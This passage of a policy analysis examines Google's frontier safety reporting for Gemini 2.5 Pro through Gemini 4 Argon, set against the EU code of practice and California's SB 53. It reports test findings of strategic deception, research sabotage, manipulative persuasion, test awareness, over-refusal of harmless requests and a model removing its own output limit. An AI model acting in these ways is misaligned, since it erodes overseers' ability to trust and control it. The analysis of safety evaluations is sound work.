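Google first gave access to Gemini 4 Argon to people working in cyber defense. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, described them as "a very limited group of testers", and Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, as trusted cyber defenders. Google planned to extend access next to paying API customers and Ultra subscribers, but gave no date.

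The early users probably came through the Fairwind Program, which Google had launched on 2 September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the program under trusted access. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, it offers advanced models early to "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. ThreatCluster counted more than 650 partners in September, though Schenck's description suggests not all of them got Argon.

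Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* explains that such early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the same capabilities. This addresses a weakness of the 2.5 Pro launch, which gave defenders no head start.

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was opening the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google's list gives the same date for the model card. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which sets out the company's approach to safety, is time-stamped two hours after the launch post. The cover of the safety report is dated only "October 2026", but Google most likely released it on 13 October too.

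Argon's card came out on the first day that anyone on the internet could use the model, and the parliamentarians' complaint was about a model that was open in the same way. Argon's documents were at least 13 days late if "the public" includes anyone outside Google who had access. But a government agency or hospital that Google has chosen is in a very different position from an anonymous user of a free app. Google can check who its partners are, and limited access of this kind is one of the main ways to learn about a model before releasing it.

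Google has so far limited access to its specialized cyber models, offering 3.5 Flash Cyber as a pilot and 3.8 Flash Cyber through Fairwind. Its list of model cards has no separate card for either, the kind of gap Kevin Bankston had worried about. If Google opens one of these models to the public, the timing of its card will matter more than it would for an ordinary Flash model.

### Previews, experimental models and the missing timetable

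Google now publishes model cards for its leading preview models on the day it releases them, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. This is a real change from March 2025, when Google treated early access as a reason to delay publishing a card.

3 Pro and 3.1 Pro started as previews, so they don't show whether Google would publish a card for a model it called experimental. The footnote about 2.0 Pro suggests that it might not. Google could avoid the problem by no longer calling its strongest models experimental, but it does not seem to have promised this.

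Google also appears never to have published a timetable for its safety documents, one of PauseAI's three demands. The closest it came was the short-lived note about one technical report per model family. In the cards for Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Google says only that it may update them "from time-to-time". On *Frontier safety*, a page about its testing, Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports for full results and its model cards for summaries, but doesn't say when either will appear.

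Google says in the 3.1 Pro card that it evaluates models "at a fixed cadence" and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. It doesn't give the interval, and regular testing doesn't guarantee that the results are published on schedule.

PauseAI had also asked for a definition of deployment, which version 2.0 of Google's framework lacked. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the framework requires an approved safety case only before "general availability deployment", which excludes previews.

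Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. It added a glossary and a section on governance, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, called "thin". The review found that the framework still relied on Google's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Defining deployment in such a framework would help settle when Google has to test a model, but Google would still need a separate rule on when to publish the results.

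Both demands would have made a difference to the February upgrade. Under PauseAI's definition, Google deployed 3.1 Pro on the day Ultra subscribers could first use it inside Deep Think, whatever the product was called. If there had also been a published deadline, Calvin would have known whether the card was late, and Google could not have answered that its framework did not require a card.

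## Did later documents report frontier safety results as fully?

The detail in Google's frontier safety reporting varied after Gemini 2.5 Pro. By June 2025, Google had published that model's scores in every risk domain and disclosed that it had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but had not published its thresholds, named its outside testers or said much about its safeguards. The documents for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November were fuller. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, Google published little more than a summary, and for Gemini 4 Argon that October it published a report of more than 90 pages.

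### Deep Think and a question left open

The Deep Think card has about 13 pages on frontier safety, while the Future of Life Institute counted 8 in the expanded card for 2.5 Pro. The most serious finding was that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, the level at which a model would greatly help a low-resourced attacker cause a mass-casualty event. Google could not yet say whether the model had reached the level itself.

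To investigate, Google DeepMind brought in 15 experts, seven from outside the company. They worked through specific attack scenarios to see what help the model would give at each stage. Google then asked them how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated that it gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. This exercise and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for the alert.

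Google had not explained its verdict on 2.5 Pro this well, but the explanation has no numbers. Google acknowledged that the experts gave varying estimates of an attack's chance of success without the model. The variation matters because a model that doubles that chance adds one successful attack per 1,000 attempts if the chance was 1 in 1,000, but 100 if it was 1 in 10. Google withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but it could probably have published the range of estimates without helping an attacker.

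Google also described its safeguards in more detail than before. To stop dangerous answers, it put protections in the model and in the software around it. An automated system reviewed usage and flagged possible misuse to human reviewers, including weapons specialists. Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders. Because these reviews happen after a conversation, they can't stop the first dangerous answer. Google argued that building a weapon would take many interactions over a long period, giving it more chances to notice the misuse. That is plausible for a careless attacker, but a careful one might spread the questions over several accounts. Google wrote that red teams tested the safeguards, but it did not publish how often the teams got past them.

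Deep Think averaged 0.96 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches the human reference solutions. Google had reported 0.73 for 2.5 Pro in May. On the older set of cyber challenges, Deep Think solved 3 of the 13 hard ones and all 13 medium ones, up from 10 medium ones for the March version of 2.5 Pro. Google still ruled out Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which concerns low-cost attacks on weakly defended organizations, because the model struggled with the hardest challenges. That argument was already weak for 2.5 Pro, and Deep Think's results on the medium challenges weakened it further.

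Google published other unflattering results. Deep Think broke the text policies much less often than 2.5 Pro, but it scored 9.9 points worse on following instructions safely because it sometimes refused harmless requests. Google also disclosed that it had run the frontier safety tests on a preliminary version of Deep Think that differed slightly from the released one, though it did not think the differences mattered.

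The card's main weakness was outside testing, though Google was open about how much remained unfinished. Google gave only interim results for weapons and cyberattacks, and the outside tests for deceptive alignment were still going on. It did not name the testers or say when they had received the model.

In November, Google answered the question about weapons in one sentence of its report on the next model, writing that its later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not publish the analysis, so outsiders could not check its answer to the most serious question that any of its model cards had left open.

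### A separate report for Gemini 3 Pro

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google put a one-page table of frontier safety results in the model card and the details in a separate 25-page document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report comes closer to explaining the verdicts than any earlier Google document.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6 of Google's 12 hard cyber challenges in June, and Google had not said how many a model would have to solve to reach Cyber Uplift Level 1. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, and Google still placed it below that level. Google's main evidence was that the model could not finish any of 13 new, harder challenges, each of which simulates a complete attack in several stages.

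Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges counted as solved. Its experts included both to be cautious, because they thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. Google also warned that the scores were not strictly comparable with those of older models, because it had given Gemini 3 Pro better tools, including web search. Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts at each challenge than 2.5 Pro (75 rather than 100), so extra attempts don't explain the improvement.

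Replacing a test makes sense once a model can pass nearly all of it. But the new test is better at showing whether a model can attack alone than how much it would help a human attacker, which is what Cyber Uplift Level 1 is about. A model that finished none of the 13 attacks could still do most of each one and leave a person to complete the rest. Google did not report how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each attack.

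By then, Google had also redefined the level. To reach it, a model had to give enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas before it had to cut the overall cost of an attack to a tenth. Google said it had studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate. This comes much closer to explaining how Google gets from test scores to money saved, but Google did not publish the estimates or say how much additional harm would count as severe.

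The revised definitions make it harder to compare the results for biological and other weapons. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in August. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a test of gene cloning and about as well as earlier models on a virology test, yet Google reported it as below the threshold. Google said its updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and relied less on capability in isolation. That may be a better way to measure risk, but it means the absence of an alert in November doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think.

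The evidence was fairly reassuring. Experts asked the model for help with each stage of an attack and compared its answers with what a person could find on the web. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was not already online. Outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users, but was of little use to less trained users and sometimes set them back.

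Google also considered early results from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories, the only outside testing group Google named in the report, compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Such trials are valuable because written tests can't show whether someone can carry out delicate laboratory work. But this trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google published no figures from it.

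Harmful manipulation was a new domain in the framework. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than 2.5 Pro. In separate tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, even when it wasn't instructed to persuade anyone.

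Outside testers reported some of the least favorable findings. Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. The testers also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection or understanding its own situation. The model had solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Google deserves credit for publishing the testers' finding, but its reply depends on the model's limited abilities and needs checking again with every more capable model.

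Google also checked whether Gemini 3 Pro had recognized that it was being tested, since a model that does so might deliberately perform badly. In several transcripts, the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment. In one, from training, it wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Google found no case of deliberate underperformance.

The report is less convincing on AI research. Google argued that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark [RE-Bench] remains low". But the model's average score, which Google later gave as 1.04, was slightly better than that of the human reference solutions. Google presumably meant low compared with its alert threshold, which it has not published. Its better argument, in the same passage, was that RE-Bench covers only a small part of a researcher's work.

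Three months before the report, the parliamentarians had asked for the names of the outside testers and the dates of their access. Google named only Panoplia and did not say when the testers had received the model. The outside testers worked on an earlier version, as Google's own staff did for most of the weapons tests and all the misalignment tests. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran a limited set of further weapons tests to check.

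### The summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 as its "most advanced model for complex tasks". The model card has nine numbered pages, fewer than three of them about frontier safety, and Google did not publish a separate report.

In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Google had run its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary. He called this "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable", and a very poor precedent for a model that might be among the best in the world.

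Google DeepMind did give some details about the gains in machine learning research, so he was slightly too harsh to write that Google had reported impressive gains without giving details. The average RE-Bench score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27. On the task of speeding up a training script, the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds the human solution takes.

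For manipulation, Google reported a highest odds ratio of 3.6 on the measures of belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If the flashcards changed the minds of 20% of readers, for example, the odds would be 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, so the chatbot would change the minds of about 47%. Google did not publish the underlying percentages in the card. It said the result was below its alert threshold, but again did not say what the threshold was.

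Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on cybersecurity, where Google gave no scores. Google reported that 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. Three months earlier, it had supported the same verdict on Gemini 3 Pro by reporting that the model could not finish any of the 13 complete attacks. Readers of the new card needed to know whether 3.1 Pro could finish any, but Google did not report this.

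Google did answer one question about Deep Think by testing 3.1 Pro both with and without it. Noam Brown had argued that companies should test their models with a lot of computation. On cyber tasks, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think once Google accounted for the cost of running it, and it did not appear more capable even with a large amount of computation. These results are useful and fairly reassuring, but Google gave no figures for them either.

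Google's description of the weapons tests became more worrying. It had written that Gemini 3 Pro provided "accurate and occasionally actionable information", but for 3.1 Pro it wrote "highly accurate and actionable information". Google still found that 3.1 Pro's instructions for critical stages were not novel or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. The new wording suggests that the model's answers improved, but Google gave no test scores or expert assessments to show by how much.

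The results on situational awareness also deserved more than a few lines. In November, Google had relied on Gemini 3 Pro's weakness in this area to argue that the model's deceptive behavior was unlikely to cause severe harm. That argument was weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. One requires the model to detect a strict limit on the length of its output and change its own settings to remove it. Google reported that results on the other challenges were inconsistent and that the model's stealth was about the same as before, so the verdict may well have been right, but it gave no total for the 11 challenges.

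Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention any outside testing. Outsiders had found deceptive behavior in Gemini 3 Pro, but the card does not show whether they checked for it in 3.1 Pro, which has better situational awareness. On safeguards, Google wrote only that it continued to use them in the weapons and cyber domains, and it referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro documents.

### Whether "once per model family" explains the summary

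In the spring of 2025, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release". If it applied the same rule to its framework reports, it would publish one for Gemini 3 Pro but not for 3.1 Pro, because both belong to the Gemini 3 family.

Google does not seem to have announced such a rule for these reports, and its later cards omit the sentence about technical reports. But Google did publish a long report for the first model in each of the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 families, which fits the rule. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page of safety reports listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

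Another possibility is that Google writes a long report for any model that becomes its strongest. 3.1 Pro counts against that, since Google described it as its most advanced model and it had only a summary. The Flash models would also count against it if one of them had become Google's strongest without getting a report.

None of them clearly did. After releasing 3.5 Flash, Google still described 3.1 Pro to cloud customers as "our most advanced reasoning Gemini model". In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* described that model as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models", which implies it was usually a little behind them. Google DeepMind's list of model cards shows no new Pro model between 3.1 Pro in February and Argon in October. A Flash model may have beaten 3.1 Pro at some tasks, but 3.1 Pro was probably the strongest publicly available Gemini model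 for almost eight months. During that time, Google's full report described 3.1 Pro's predecessor.

A rule of one report per family can therefore explain why Google published only a summary, but it doesn't make the summary adequate. The 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. That report explains how the tests work, so Google didn't need to repeat the explanation. But Google published the report in November 2025, so it can't contain the test results for 3.1 Pro, which came out the following February. Google had already run a full evaluation of 3.1 Pro and could have supplied most of the missing information by adding an appendix with the scores.

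The rule causes less trouble when a smaller model is clearly weaker than one Google has already tested. Google DeepMind reasoned in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that 3 Flash was less capable than 3 Pro, so the company could rely on the 3 Pro results, as it had relied on 2.5 Pro's results for 2.5 Flash.

Google used a riskier version of this argument in September 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the company had tested 3.7 Flash under its framework and found that it reached none of the critical capability levels and none of the "tracked" capability levels that version 3.1 of the framework also uses. Google relied on those results for 3.8 Flash because it had found that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities or material improvements in the domains the framework covers.

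Google had reasoned from a stronger model to a weaker one with 3 Flash, but with 3.8 Flash it reasoned from an older model to an improved one, so its conclusion depends on how much had improved. Google Cloud told customers that 3.8 Flash delivered "substantial gains" over 3.7 Flash, including in software engineering and in tasks where the model works on its own for many steps. Those skills are useful for hacking and for AI research. The gains don't necessarily contradict Google's conclusion, since a model can get better at building websites without getting better at breaking into them, but readers would need scores from both models to judge whether that had happened here.

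The Flash cards are also hard to follow because Google wrote several of them as updates to earlier ones. A reader looking for the safety policies in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* has to go to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, and from there to the card for 3 Flash. In the known limitations sections of the 3.6 card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the company wrote that it was still working on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It added that it had "recently strengthened" its frontier safety mitigations, but didn't explain there what had changed.

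### The Gemini 4 Argon report

The Gemini 4 Argon Safety and Security Report is by far the longest of these documents. Google devotes around 80 pages of it to frontier safety, more than three times the length of the whole Gemini 3 Pro report. It covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a category that combines the risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models.

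The biggest change is in what Google reports about its safeguards. In the earlier documents, it listed its protections and said that red teams tested them. The Argon report has eight pages on how well the safeguards work, including evaluations of their coverage and their resistance to jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. Google also explains how it judges the severity of a jailbreak.

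Evidence that safeguards work becomes more important as models improve. Google could argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to release because it lacked certain abilities. The case for releasing a model with more of those abilities depends more on whether its safeguards hold, and outsiders can't judge that from a list of safeguards.

The tests of cyber safeguards don't cover every user, however. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google first gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders without its cyber guardrails. Defenders have good reason to want this version, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is less useful for finding weaknesses. For these users, Google's main protection is choosing whom to admit.

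Google describes independent external testing in a general section and in separate sections on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Each is about a page long, while Google's own assessment of manipulation takes up about 11 pages. Google had also reported outside results separately for each of these domains in the Gemini 3 Pro report, but had not mentioned them in the 3.1 Pro card. The weapons chapter also has a section on whether the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed.

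Google concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. An assessment of its own researchers' work is more direct evidence than RE-Bench can give. It is also harder for outsiders to check than RE-Bench, which anyone can run, because only Google can examine its own research.

Google discusses loss of control at greater length than any other risk. It assesses the model against its tracked and critical levels, then considers the risk as a whole. About three pages cover the key assumptions behind its conclusions, which lets critics dispute a particular step in the argument instead of having to accept or reject the whole conclusion. Google also assesses the model's alignment, including whether it cheats on tasks or oversteps its instructions. Google's own tests for 2.5 Pro had mostly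 measured whether the model could undermine human control, while the alignment assessment also covers what the model tends to do.

### How the documents compare

The 2025 outside ratings of Google's reporting came before most of these improvements, since Reed and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both rated the 2.5 Pro card. The Gemini 3 Pro report would probably score higher than that card on a checklist like the one Reed and colleagues used, because Google added comparisons with information on the web and described several more kinds of test. The 3.1 Pro card would probably score lower.

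Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that Google did not say what result would change its mind, and it still did not in the Gemini 3 documents. Outsiders can infer lower limits for some thresholds from Google's verdicts. Google placed 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for AI research, so a model would apparently need to average above 1.27 on RE-Bench to set off an alert. The manipulation threshold must similarly be above an odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change. These limits are not very informative, because each new model that stays below a threshold could raise them, and Google could move the thresholds without outsiders noticing.

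The table compares the documents for the Pro, Deep Think and Argon models.

| Document | Scores | Thresholds and reasons | External testers | Safeguards | Unfavorable findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, expanded card and technical report | In every domain | No numerical thresholds; reasons often brief | Unnamed; several weeks with the May preview | Little detail | Cyber alert |
| 2.5 Deep Think card | In every domain | No numerical thresholds; expert exercise explained | Unnamed, no access dates; interim results only | Detailed description, no test results | Weapons alert, with the critical level undecided |
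| 3 Pro card and framework report | In every domain | No numerical thresholds; fuller reasons | One named, for a trial of 2.5 Pro; no access dates | General description, no test results | Cyber alert; deception in limited circumstances; more frequent manipulative techniques |
| 3.1 Pro card | For AI research and manipulation; none for weapons or cyber | No numerical thresholds; brief reasons | None mentioned | Mostly refers to 3 Pro documents | Cyber alert; much better results on three situational awareness challenges |
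| 4 Argon report | Capability assessments in every domain | Assessments against critical levels, and in some domains tracked levels | About a page each on weapons, cyber and manipulation | Eight pages on coverage and resistance to jailbreaks | Includes a section on cheating and overreach |

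## Criticism, company policy or law as the cause of change

Criticism, Google's own plans and new laws could each explain why its safety documents grew after April 2025. These causes can act together, and they influence one another. California's legislators, for example, justified a reporting law partly by pointing out that voluntary reporting was inconsistent. Asking what best explains each document is therefore more useful than looking for a single cause.

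### The case for criticism

Criticism would explain the expanded Gemini 2.5 Pro card well. Complaints began in the week of the launch, and Google added the frontier safety results on 28 April, 19 days after Nolan and Kahn's article. By 9 May it had corrected or replaced its results in two of the four domains, which suggests that it had published them in a hurry.

The timing is even closer for the parliamentarians' letter, which appeared on 29 August. Google named outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro the same day, after leaving a question about government testers unanswered since April. The letter seems the most likely reason Google gave the names that day.

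Public pressure got Google to answer about one model, but it didn't change what Google routinely disclosed about outside testers. Less than three months later, Google named only one outside testing group in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, and it mentioned none in the card for 3.1 Pro.

Criticism is also unlikely to have caused the testing itself. Google had adopted its framework in 2024, and its researchers had described the new cyber benchmark shortly before the launch. Critics are more likely to have affected whether and when Google published the results.

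### The case for company policy

The best evidence that Google already planned to publish more is in the first model card. On 16 April, 12 days before the expansion, Google promised in that card to report regularly on dangerous capabilities, with the first report coming soon. Kevin Bankston criticized the card afterwards, so his criticism can't have prompted the promise.

However, Google had already faced three weeks of criticism when it made that promise. Its statement to Fortune on 2 April, a week after the launch, is the earliest known sign that it meant to publish more. Google would need a document from before 25 March to show that the plan didn't depend on the critics. On 9 May, it also dropped the promise of regular reports, which is odd if they were settled policy.

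Google's delay of Deep Think is better evidence that company policy caused a change. Google said on 20 May 2025 that it was holding the model back for more safety tests. PauseAI's protest and the parliamentarians' letter came later, and no reporting law yet applied. The bad press that spring may still have influenced the decision.

The Frontier Safety Framework would be the obvious place for a lasting Google policy on publication. Google has issued two new versions of it since the dispute, and neither commits the company to publishing test results.

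Version 3.0, which Google published on 22 September 2025, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It extended safety-case reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level for AI research. It also tied testing more closely to releases. Google would assess the risks of a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and reassess later versions that had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In version 2.0, Google had said only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly.

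In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, Google introduced tracked capability levels, at which a model may pose a risk of significant but not severe harm. It also said that it assesses a new frontier model "prior to the first external deployment". It defined external deployments as releases to entities outside Google, so a public preview counts as one, whatever Google calls it. This gives PauseAI most of the definition it had asked for, though Google may skip the assessment for small, private releases that it judges to be low-risk. Both new versions also require approval of a safety case before external deployment. ConductAtlas's summary, which ties that approval to general availability, fits version 2.0 better.

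Other changes in version 3.1 gave Google more discretion. An improved version of a model now needs a full reassessment only if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. When a model crosses an alert threshold but remains far from the critical level, Google's response may include "updating the alert threshold". Correcting an oversensitive threshold could be sensible, but outsiders would not see the change.

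The disclosure rules hardly changed from version 2.0 and still mainly concern informing governments about a serious unmitigated risk. The Gemini 3 Pro and Argon reports disclosed much more than Google had promised the public in the framework.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the changes in version 3.0 to lessons from earlier versions and to work with experts in industry, academia and government. It mentions neither critics nor legislation, but the wording of both versions suggests that new laws had some influence.

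### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks to such things as public health and security. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers can meet these duties.

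Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the law, but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Google signed the EU's code of practice. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported on 30 July 2025 that the company would accept the whole code, despite reservations about copyright and innovation. Two days later, Kroet (2025) counted Google among the first 26 or so signatories, and the European Commission's official list includes the company.

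The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

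Under the code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. By the time the model is on the market, the developer must also have given a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include all relevant test results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, include any available reports from outside evaluators that confidentiality permits, and justify the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable.

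Such a report would address many of the complaints about the Gemini 2.5 Pro documents, but the public may never see it. Developers publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information from it. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the code as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one they have already assessed.

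### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies more directly to what the public can read. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the most extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Google.

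These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that a model card can serve as the report, so Google didn't have to create a new kind of document.

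The requirement is for summaries, so a developer need not publish its scores, alert thresholds or testers' names. It can also redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions. The California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in an official analysis.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
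| Report to government | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Report to the public | Summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summary of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement |
| Deadline | Model Report by market launch, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | Public report by deployment; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
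| Duties began | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |

The EU can impose much larger penalties. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% of turnover is more than $10 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

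SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about complying with it. That gives Google a stronger reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to promise less in it. In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year. In version 3.1, published after SB 53 took effect, Google promised only to review the framework once a year and to decide for itself whether to update it, as the law allows.

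Version 3.1 has other signs of California's influence. Google added a description of its internal governance and a test for whether a model has had a "substantial modification". Both relate to subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover. A footnote now links to Anthropic's page about complying with the law.

Version 3.0 has more in common with the EU code. Google borrowed the term "systemic risk" and used almost the same words as the code to describe when it would revise its framework early. Harmful manipulation, the new risk domain in version 3.0, is one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess. But developers had helped to shape the code, so some of the shared ideas may have come from them.

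### New York's RAISE Act and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill on frontier models, can't explain any of the 2025 documents. It was still pending in October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The governor signed it that December, and its requirements were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after the Argon release. Google may have prepared for it in 2026, but SB 53 already required public safety summaries by then.

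Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, two weeks before Google published the Argon report. Google probably could not have tested the model and written more than 90 pages in that time. The steps Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, were also about internal safety teams and outside auditors. If those auditors gain access to Google's test results, the accord could affect later documents.

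### Comparing the explanations with the dates

No reporting law could have required Google to publish the expanded card in April 2025, because the EU duties began three months later and California had not yet passed its bill. Google knew that the EU rules were coming, which may have encouraged it to develop the tests, but this doesn't explain why it published the results on 28 April. The most likely explanation is that Google already had the tests under way and that criticism made it publish sooner or in more detail.

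Google's timetable would not have met the later rules. If SB 53 had applied and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a summary of the results by 25 March. Under the EU code, it would have had to send the full report to the AI Office by about 15 April, even with the longest extension.

Google released 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, one day before the EU duties began, with a model card that had 13 pages on frontier safety. The law did not yet require that card, although Google had already agreed to sign the code and may have been preparing for it. The release date also put the model among the existing models for which enforcement starts in 2027, but there is no evidence that Google chose the date for this reason.

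The EU rules are a better explanation for the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google released that model in November 2025, about 15 weeks after the duties began and six weeks before SB 53 took effect. If Google followed the code, it had to write a detailed report for the AI Office anyway, so a public version would have taken little extra work. But the code required at most a public summary. The one-page table in the model card might have met that requirement, and Google chose to publish another 25 pages.

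Gemini 3 Flash came out a month later and attracted less attention. SB 53 did not yet apply, and because Google considered the model less capable than 3 Pro, it may also have qualified for the EU exemption for similarly safe models. Google still published a card, which supports the view that publishing cards had become routine, though a Flash card required little new testing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, when both sets of duties applied, but its public documentation was much thinner. The laws require only summaries to be public, so Google decides how much more detail to publish. It could also have sent the AI Office a full report that outsiders never saw.

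Google may not have met even the minimum set by California's SB 53. The law requires a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention outside testing. Google may have published that information elsewhere.

Google also gave Ultra subscribers the new model inside Deep Think about a week before it published the card. Under SB 53, making a frontier model available to a third party for use counts as deploying it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, which doesn't describe ordinary subscribers. If 3.1 Pro passed the computing threshold, which is likely for Google's most advanced model at the time, the report seems to have been about a week late. Google's reply that the upgrade triggered no requirement under its own framework would not settle this, because the duty to publish comes from the law.

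Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders about two weeks before publishing the model's safety documents. SB 53 did not yet require a report if the defenders received the model mainly to evaluate it, but the law may have required one from the first day if they received it mainly to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The Argon report fits the legal explanation well. Google published it ten weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Its title, the Safety & Security Report, echoes the "Safety and Security" chapter of the EU code, and the report covers the same four risks as that chapter. It also has a long section on how well the safeguards work, the kind of material the AI Office expects. Much of the report could be a public version of what Google had to prepare for regulators.

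But the other explanations also predict a long report. Like Gemini 3 Pro, Argon was the first model in a new family, and it was more capable, so Google had more to explain. Neither law required Google to publish 80 pages on frontier safety.

### Official action and the evidence that would settle the question

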